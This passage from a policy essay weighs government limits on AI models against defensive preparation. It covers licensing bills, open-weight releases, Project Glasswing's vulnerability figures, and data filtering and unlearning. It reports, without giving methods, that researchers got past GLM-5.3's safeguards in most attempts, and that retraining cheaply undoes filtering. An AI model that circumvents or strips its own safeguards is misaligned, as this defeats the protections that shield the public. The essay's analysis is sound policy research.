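| Who tests the models | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer must obtain approval | No binding federal safety standards |

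Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. The regulator could limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities, and could require human oversight that would in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

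The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other rules would not apply for 18 months. Open-weight models are now roughly three to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. If that gap holds, people could download a model with today's most advanced abilities about a year before those rules took effect, which would be too late to control the abilities that prompted the bill, though the rules would still cover later models.

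It is also uncertain whether the three bills will pass. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senators were negotiating a separate proposal at the time. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block a release and let the company challenge that decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

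In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. A legal process protects companies from arbitrary orders, but if the government has to prove too much before it can act, it may lose powers it already uses.

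### Models published in China

An American licence is hard to enforce against developers that release models from China, such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Anyone barred from Fable 5 in June could still have used Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 for the task that alarmed the government. This weakens the case for strict rules on American developers, but only for abilities that Chinese models already have.

Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. Withholding Ergo would deny attackers very little, unless it had some specialised ability that Kimi lacked. Withholding a model well ahead of everything already available would deny them more. A publication rule could therefore compare each new release with the best models people can already download, and officials would have to update the comparison as better models appeared.

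Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is the supply of chips, since a Chinese developer with fewer chips may take longer to train its next model. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the existing chip controls modest and accept that reasonable people disagree about how far to take them. They think such controls are better at preserving a country's technological lead than at preventing a capability from spreading widely.

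Governments could also ban domestic companies from using Chinese models. This might keep a power company from relying on software with a hidden weakness. It would do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal willing to attack a hospital would also be willing to break a rule about downloads. The ban would burden legitimate users too. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that open-weight models are rapidly gaining popularity in the United States.

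An agreement with China would cover Chinese developers directly. Hendrycks and colleagues think such an agreement is possible because terrorists with capable models would threaten both the United States and China. But a Chinese company that publishes its models gains users and attention immediately, while the benefit of withholding them is spread across the world. For the agreement to work, the Chinese government would have to care enough about misuse to overrule its companies.

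### When a restriction becomes extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor identify three features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harms that officials expect but have not yet observed, especially when a milder measure would also work. It puts the burden on people who would not cause the harm themselves. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a control has, the more justification they demand.

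The order of 12 June had all three. Nobody had shown that the bypass had caused harm, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the department acted through a private letter with no vote or consultation. The MONITOR Act would also restrict developers before any harm occurred, but Congress would have debated it and voters could hold its supporters responsible. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules are even easier to defend on this test. They would make a developer pay when its own model did something unintended, leaving less room to argue that someone else was to blame.

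Narayanan and Kapoor's larger fear is that controls will escalate. If a restriction on hosted models fails because people turn to downloads, the government has a reason to restrict downloads. If foreign developers continue to publish, officials may want to control which research people can share. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of controls where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every release or prevent researchers from moving abroad.

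Their essay appeared in May 2026, and the Anthropic order, the limits on GPT-5.6 and licensing bills followed over the next seven months. But controls can also loosen, as when the Commerce Department withdrew its order in less than three weeks. Some of the pressure for new rules also came from incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, so not all of it can be attributed to the failure of earlier restrictions.

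Hendrycks and colleagues set some limits on how far they would go. They reject the mass removal of foreign researchers, and they say they want controls aimed at terrorists and small rogue states, not at keeping AI from every other country. These limits may be difficult to maintain as training becomes cheaper.

### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Few factories can make advanced chips, so Narayanan and Kapoor somewhat overstate the case when they say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. But a country needs more uranium for every bomb it builds, while a developer who has used chips to train a model once can then copy it for almost nothing.

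The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also stable, whereas the computation needed for a fixed AI ability keeps falling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can plan around that figure for years.

Physical barriers explain only part of the success of nuclear nonproliferation. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. About 30 countries are known to have at least explored building them, so most of the world's nearly 200 states never seriously tried. Many of those were too poor or lacked the expertise, but Japan and Germany could probably have built a bomb. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built.

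Countries had good reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Some relied on an American promise of protection and feared losing it. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programmes under American pressure for this reason. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons could get help with civil nuclear power if they accepted inspections. Building a bomb was also expensive and might encourage a neighbour to build one.

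A government could offer AI developers similar incentives. It could give cheap computing power or public contracts to companies that tested their models before publishing them, and make those that published models carelessly pay for some of the damage. Countries could offer others access to advanced hosted models in return for a promise to prevent the release of dangerous weights. These measures need less surveillance than a system that relies on catching every violation.

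Limits on access to AI models would be harder to sustain than the nuclear nonproliferation bargain. A country can give up the bomb and still have electricity from nuclear power, but a company that agrees not to publish its best model may lose customers to one that does. Holdouts also do more damage. North Korea's weapons program added one nuclear state, whereas a dangerous model published by a single developer can be obtained by anyone, including groups that never agreed to the limits.

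### Encryption and free speech

During the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software much as it treated weapons, requiring exporters to get permission. It also wanted a way to read encrypted communications. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his encryption program spread abroad. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed most of these restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

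As in June 2026, rules about foreigners affected Americans. The browser company Netscape made a version with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for export, but the strong version was so inconvenient to get that many Americans used the weak one. In 1995 a French researcher broke the weak version's encryption in about eight days with ordinary computers. Websites kept supporting weak encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many secure connections to use it.

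This is strong evidence against restricting tools that mostly protect people. It is relevant to AI models that find software flaws, because defenders need them too, but much less relevant to a model that helps someone design a virus. When criminals encrypt their messages, police can often find other evidence, but there is no comparable alternative once an engineered disease has spread.

Free speech protections are another obstacle to controls on publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Zimmermann had already published his program's code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Printing a model with a trillion weights would take a billion pages, at 1,000 weights per page. Weights also differ from source code because nobody learns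 an idea by reading them, though researchers do use them to study how models work and to communicate results.

Vagle thinks it is unclear whether courts will treat model weights as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. When they have allowed them, they have generally expected clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The order on Anthropic's models would have been a poor example to follow because it gave the company no standard to meet and set no date for a decision.

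The court protections would slow the government but would not always stop it. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, because the possible harm was so great. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

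## What a restriction that leaks can still achieve

Limits on access to AI may not last much longer than the court order against *The Progressive*, but they could still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. During Toner's adaptation buffer, defenders know which capability is coming and most attackers can't yet get it. Toner suggests using this period for large projects, such as building the best models' abilities into widely used security software, planning how the economy would recover from major cyberattacks, and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

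Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when the capability becomes widely available, for instance by holding back open releases for a year or two. They can also forecast the capability sooner, so that defenders start earlier. Toner thought the time to start had already come for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of giving such help. Hong and colleagues' trial later found that most beginners with AI still failed in the laboratory, so that warning may have been early, though an early warning does little harm if people respond by stockpiling masks.

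### A simple model of delay

The illustrative model below uses invented numbers and assumes that monthly harm is proportional to the number of exposed systems and to the share of attackers who have the capability. Defenders repair systems at a steady rate *r*, so the share still exposed after *t* months is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. If every attacker gets the capability immediately, the total harm over all time is the area under that curve, 1/*r*.

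A restriction now lasts *d* months. A share *q* of attackers get the capability anyway, and everyone has it afterwards. The harm during the restriction is *q*(1 − *e*⁻ʳᵈ)/*r*, and the harm after it is *e*⁻ʳᵈ/*r*. Compared with immediate access for everyone, total harm falls by

(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*⁻ʳᵈ)

A restriction that leaks reduces harm by the share of attackers it keeps out, multiplied by the share of vulnerable systems that defenders repair before it ends. If the number of vulnerable systems halves every year, defenders repair about 29% of them during a six-month restriction. If 20% of attackers get access anyway, the restriction reduces harm by 80% of 29%, or about 23%.

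| Length of restriction | No leakage | 20% of attackers get access | 50% get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| 6 months | 29% | 23% | 15% |
| 12 months | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 24 months | 75% | 60% | 38% |

If defenders repair nothing, the restriction only postpones the attacks. A hospital gains six months of normal work, which is worth something, but then faces the same danger it would have faced at the start without the restriction.

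A restriction may also slow defenders down, because many of them want the same model. If they work at a slower rate *s* until it ends, the reduction in harm becomes

(1 − *qr*/*s*)(1 − *e*⁻ˢᵈ)

This is positive only if *q* is smaller than *s*/*r*. At half the normal pace, defenders repair 16% of systems in six months instead of 29%, so the attackers who do have access face more exposed systems, and the reduction drops from 23% to about 10%. If half the attackers had access, the reduction would be zero, and with any more leakage the restriction would do more harm than open release. A restriction therefore works much better if it makes exceptions for defenders. The US government's order of 12 June instead led Anthropic to cut off defenders as well.

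Early warning has no leakage, because no attacker has the capability yet. Six months of repairs before the capability appears would reduce harm by 29%, or by 16% if defenders worked at half pace because they also lacked the new model. Six months of early repairs at full pace, followed by the six-month restriction with 20% leakage, would reduce harm by 46%.

The model leaves out several things that would make a delay less valuable. Attackers can spend the time choosing targets and breaking into networks with ordinary tools, then strike as soon as they get the better AI model. The 20% with early access may include foreign intelligence services, which can do far more than 20% of the damage. Some equipment can never be repaired, and programmers keep writing software with new flaws. Toner adds that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at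 hacking, which would leave no buffer.

A developer can also use the delay to build better safeguards, a benefit the model leaves out. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a real test of such a delay. Anthropic (2026) launched it on 7 April with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers to power, water and healthcare companies (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

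Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations is a sensible way to restrict a model without slowing defence much, because one software maker's fix can protect everyone who installs it. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

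Access has widened in stages since then. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already let vetted security professionals use its models with fewer safeguards. In October, Anthropic merged the program with Glasswing into three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Nobody has published how many the partners have fixed in total. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), outsiders cannot see the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products.

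Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and of what the maintainers, often volunteers, have done about them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for reports and patches in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
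| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched more than 500 flaws between May and November, but the number of reports without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports were only weeks old, and others will turn out to be duplicates or harmless.

The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives a lower figure of 217 repairs. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers are known to have released a fix. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article with an advertisement, but even 629 is small beside 37,966.

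Human checking is the main bottleneck. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November, and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered free scans to projects that wanted them, with some reports going to maintainers unchecked. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves. VulnCheck found that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down in May.

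If checking and repair are the bottleneck, giving Mythos Preview to everyone would not have produced many more repairs, so the restriction probably did not hold open-source defenders back much. But it also did them little good. On the pessimistic assumption that the patched share of reports (12% after seven months) measures how fast exposure is falling, exposure would take about three years to halve, and the six-month restriction with 20% leakage would reduce harm by only about 9%.

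Companies can move faster when they repair their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, so those repairs didn't depend on access to a restricted model.

### How long the restriction held

The restriction on Mythos Preview leaked almost at once. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access through an outside contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A few intruders are a small share of the world's attackers, but the incident shows that each partner and contractor adds another way in.

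Attackers may also have had part of the capability already. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, Anthropic mainly kept attackers from using a model that is better at writing exploits, the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest improvement.

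That advantage lasted less than five months. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at hacking. If exposure halves yearly, a two-week delay reduces harm by less than 3% even with no leakage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary measures with the lasting approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

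The safeguards that Z.ai did add were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Writing for Anthropic on 29 September, they concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came from only one company, but attackers need only one model they can download. It arrived less than three months after the forecast, when defenders who had planned around that forecast would have been only halfway through their work.

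According to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported links does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time for investigators to find out.

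VulnCheck has found attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Perhaps few of them were useful to criminals, or perhaps defenders fixed them in time, so the low count does not show that early access to Mythos Preview reduced attacks. Mosk's study could not show this either.

### Secrecy about individual flaws

The custom of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw is also a restriction that leaks. It made sense when another person was unlikely to find the same flaw in that time. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported that this is no longer a safe assumption, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. For serious flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, it will normally wait only 30 days.

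The duplicates on Anthropic's list fit this explanation. VulnCheck counted two in early September and 1,670 in early November. Part of that increase may come from Anthropic updating the list in large batches. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had warned that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it.

A shorter disclosure deadline puts pressure on maintainers to act, but it can leave users too little time to apply the patch. Anthropic will now publish full technical details of a flaw 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45. Organisations typically take longer than 30 days to fix a critical flaw completely, so many will still be exposed when the details come out. Anthropic will agree separate timetables for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

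### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, an early language model, to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released the model in stages. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

Anthropic gave some users access to Mythos Preview before others, which let defenders start before most attackers. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages from the smallest version to the largest, and attackers and defenders got each version at the same time. Defenders could study the danger before the full model came out, but they had no better tools than anyone else. In the nine months between the first release and the full model's, researchers studied whether readers believed the model's writing, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text.

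This restriction leaked too. In August 2019 two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Since little misuse appeared even after the copy came out, the delay may not have prevented much, but it gave researchers time to study the model and did little harm.

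### How long to hold a capability back

In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. They worry that a society might rely on the restriction and prepare nothing else. A single discovery that made training cheaper could then end the restriction, and the damage would be greater because defenders had done so little to prepare. In the model, this is a restriction with *s* close to zero.

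Toner also supports limited delays, but she puts more weight on starting several ambitious projects as soon as people can see a dangerous capability coming. She has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, also mean a delay of only a year or two. Some of them worry more about AI escaping human control than about misuse, and a longer buffer against misuse does not address loss of control.

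Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. In the model, a restriction that never ends reduces harm by 1 − *q*, the share of attackers it keeps out. With 20% leakage, the reduction is 80%, far more than any short delay achieves. But leakage would have to stay at 20% even as the capability became cheaper every year and open-weight models followed only months behind the frontier.

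Each extra month of restriction also brings less benefit if defences are improving. If exposure halves every year and leakage is 20%, the first six months reduce harm by 23 percentage points, the next six by 17, and the second year by 20. The inconvenience to legitimate users doesn't shrink in the same way, so at some point it is better to release the model.

That reasoning fails where defenders cannot reduce exposure. If nobody can develop a vaccine or treatment for an engineered virus, a two-year delay spares people two years of risk but leaves them just as vulnerable afterward. The case for holding a capability back indefinitely is strongest there, provided the restriction can keep working. Where countermeasures are possible, a delay is much more useful if governments use it to prepare vaccines, masks and DNA screening.

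## Restricting only narrow hazardous capabilities

A government that relied mainly on resilience could still restrict a few capabilities against which nobody has a good defence. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for this in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their terms, nonproliferation includes removing dangerous abilities from models and limiting other developers' freedom to retrain them. They think such measures reduce resilience "with limited exceptions", but they don't list the exceptions or explain how to choose them.

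Without a rule, the list could grow after every alarming incident. The arguments on both sides suggest four conditions for a lasting restriction:

- The harm would be severe and hard to reverse. Marchant and Stevens thought precaution strongest in such cases.
- Defences are weak and unlikely to improve soon. If they are improving, a delay may be enough, and Toner supports "limited, targeted" efforts of that kind.
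- Legitimate users lose little. Otherwise the restriction weakens the people who build defences.
- Officials can enforce it for as long as necessary without having to watch more people every year.

### Pathogens, hacking and persuasion

Engineered pathogens come closest to meeting all four conditions. An epidemic could kill millions of people before a vaccine was ready. Few users of AI need to know how to make a virus more contagious, but some researchers do. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that a tool for predicting how deadly or contagious a new virus is could guide vaccine developers but also help someone design a more dangerous one.

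Enforcement is the weak point of narrow restrictions because nobody can withdraw information that is already in textbooks and public databases. A lasting restriction would have to concentrate on knowledge that isn't public yet. It is also unclear how urgent these restrictions are, since most beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at the laboratory work even with AI.

Automated hacking could also do severe damage, but it meets the other three conditions poorly because victims can usually restore their systems, defenders need the same tools, and open-weight models soon catch up. These points support a short delay in general release, with early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing. A lasting exception would have to be much narrower, perhaps covering only attacks on equipment that nobody can patch. Even that would be hard to enforce once people could download a model with strong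 general hacking skills.

Persuasion is too general a skill to restrict as a narrow hazardous capability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, want models to help people write good prose but not run disinformation campaigns. Both uses depend on the same skill, so a model that couldn't write a persuasive lie about an election would probably write a poor health leaflet too. It makes more sense to prohibit harmful uses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits election interference even by its most trusted security customers, and a company can enforce such a rule without removing a model's ability to write a speech.

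### Leaving hazardous material out of training

The available instruments differ most in what happens once a developer publishes a model's weights.

| Instrument | What it limits | Main cost | Effect after open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | What the model learns | Loses some harmless material | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Unlearning | What the model can do with knowledge it has | Possible damage to other abilities | Wears off easily |
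| Controlled datasets | What others can use for training | Delays for researchers | Continues if the data stay private |
| Vetted or verified users | Who can use the model | Identity checks, waiting and exclusion | None |
| Filters on hosted models | Which requests the model answers | Blocks harmless requests | None, because users can remove them |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms common in writing about biological threats, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Many of these were probably harmless, since a second program cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in the final stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

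The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, doing no better than guessing on 1,076 questions about weapons-related biology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The unfiltered model was not an expert either, since it could answer about half of a standard four-choice test when its training stopped. Always picking the longest answer on that test would score 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues used versions designed to make such tricks less useful.

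Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from training data, rather than whole documents, because models can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases in English documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge instead. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

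Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied data filtering to specialised models that learn from protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, with and without proteins from viruses. Even their broadest filter removed less than 5% of the data. They scored how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. On viral proteins, the score rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 either way.

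That average poorly predicts the effect of filtering on any particular pathogen. Most of the performance loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and performance on some other families barely changed. In protein sequence prediction, filtering tended to reduce performance more where the unfiltered model had done well.

All these experiments used models far smaller than today's best. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, both among Rathi and Radford's models and among the protein models. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the trend continues in frontier models.

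Filtering also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers, and training a second large model for them would be expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting each hazardous subject in its own removable part of a single model. A company could give a virologist the version with the virology module and give everyone else a version without it. It could also publish the model without that module.

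Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the method needed one training run instead of five. It also resisted tampering better than unlearning did, although they tested it only against an attacker with little data and computing power.

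### How durable the removal is

Unlearning is further training that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. It is much cheaper than training a new model, so a developer can use it when a danger is discovered after training. But it tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, even harmless customisation for another purpose quickly weakened the effect of unlearning, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. Under deliberate tampering, filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as unlearning did. Rathi and Radford also found a roughly tenfold advantage for filtering.

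Even a tenfold increase in the cost of undoing filtering can leave that cost low. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with the right data and skills could reverse the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models for less than $100 of computing. In Maiwald and colleagues' own protein models, restoring the lost performance cost less than $80, even for the largest. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much bigger models.

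For now, filtering an open-weight model mainly stops people who can't retrain one, who probably include most of the beginners biosecurity experts worry about. However, one skilled person could restore the hazardous capability and publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information it finds through a search tool. Unlearning gave some protection against this, and combining it with filtering worked best overall, but no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the information by searching gains less from the model.

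### Controlling biological data

If people can easily undo a filter once they have the missing data, it makes sense to control the most hazardous data too. The protein experiment supports this. Models needed data from a particular viral family to predict its proteins well, and did not readily generalise from other families.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for new pathogen data. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The next requires managed access and usage logs. The highest covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity. Researchers would need screening before using this data, and would work inside a secure computing system. They would submit code to run on the data, and reviewers would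 check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records in a similar way.

An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right to appeal. Unlike the new US policy on DNA screening, the controls would apply to privately funded laboratories. The main expense would be secure computers powerful enough to train AI models, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help fund a shared system for small laboratories. Other countries would need similar rules, because one foreign laboratory could publish the same kind of data.

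Covering only newly created data makes the proposal easier to enforce but also limits what it can achieve. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that such controls "could buy meaningful time" but says that nobody is doing the work to confirm this. The protein experiment begins to test the claim, though it used public data and did not measure how much new laboratory results would add.

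Controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that controls might have covered early studies of how the virus entered human cells and escaped antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 officials would have had to decide whether to do so before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Vaccine designers were using such data within days, so even a committee that met within a week could have been too slow.

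A government could make the exemption automatic whenever a new virus begins spreading between people, and require officials to justify restoring the controls. This would make data about a dangerous virus public by default, but vaccine developers wouldn't have to wait for permission.

### Checking who uses a model

Keeping a model on the developer's servers can widen access to it. Carter and Butchello sort biology tools into four risk levels and would publish only the lowest-risk tools in full. For the others, they suggest lighter checks on people who use a hosted version than on those who want the weights, because the developer can monitor how a hosted tool is used and keep its safeguards in place.

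OpenAI takes this approach by restricting access to its specialised biology model. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations that want to use it must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have safeguards against misuse and limit access to approved staff. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, but a scientist working alone would struggle to meet these conditions.

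At its launch in April, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on only six of 11 tasks in one research test. Vetting users of the specialised model therefore doesn't restrict access to much of the same ability in the general model, where the company has to rely on filters.

Filters block requests or answers that look dangerous, but they also block some harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block about ten malicious ones and 10,000 harmless ones. Security professionals are blocked more often than most users because their normal work resembles an attack. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that the company's safeguards may affect them.

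AI companies now relax some filters for users they have verified. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and to offer a more permissive model to those who passed further checks.

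Anthropic's programme has three tiers:

- Individuals and organisations doing defensive work can apply for the first. Individuals show government identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Organisations that test security by staging attacks need evidence of their expertise and background checks on staff. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Teams that test critical systems such as power grids go through a longer review involving the US government.

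Most customers must let Anthropic keep records of their use, and the company warns that its filters may still block permitted work. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also says the company will be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on or use it for other purposes.

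These checks can verify a customer's identity but not their intentions. A dishonest employee could pass them, and a thief could take over an approved account. Usage records would help the company detect either problem and end access. But the company can do nothing about someone who downloads a comparable model, as became possible when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. For hacking, verified access therefore gives defenders a head start but does not block attackers permanently.

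### Exceptions within a resilience strategy

Narayanan and Kapoor object that removing capabilities gives developers more control and draws attention away from defences at the points where attacks do damage. This objection is strong for hacking, because the people who lose access include those who fix security flaws. It is weaker for new pathogen data, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept limits on dangerous materials and equipment as a defence against bioterrorism. The most hazardous data resemble those materials in that few laboratories produce them and most people never need them.

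Data controls also nearly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that a policy do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong. If AI never becomes very good at designing viruses, the controls will mainly have wasted some researchers' time, provided the outbreak exemption works. The controls could also help supporters of open-weight models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release biology models with less worry if the data needed to make them dangerous were hard to get.

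There is a case for keeping some restrictions in biology longer than the delays Toner supports, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be patched like those in software. Bloomfield and colleagues give a different reason for controlling data. Producing the data takes money and expertise, while computing is becoming more accessible, so the data might stay scarce even as the cost of training a model falls.

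That advantage could disappear if models learned to predict the same things from public genetic sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce, and that their proposal would need revision if this approach worked more widely. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions. An expiry date would make reassessment more likely, because each restriction would end unless officials showed that it still met the four conditions. If a new vaccine protected people against a whole family of viruses, for example, scientists could regain access to data on that family without campaigning for it.

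## Concentrated power and single points of failure

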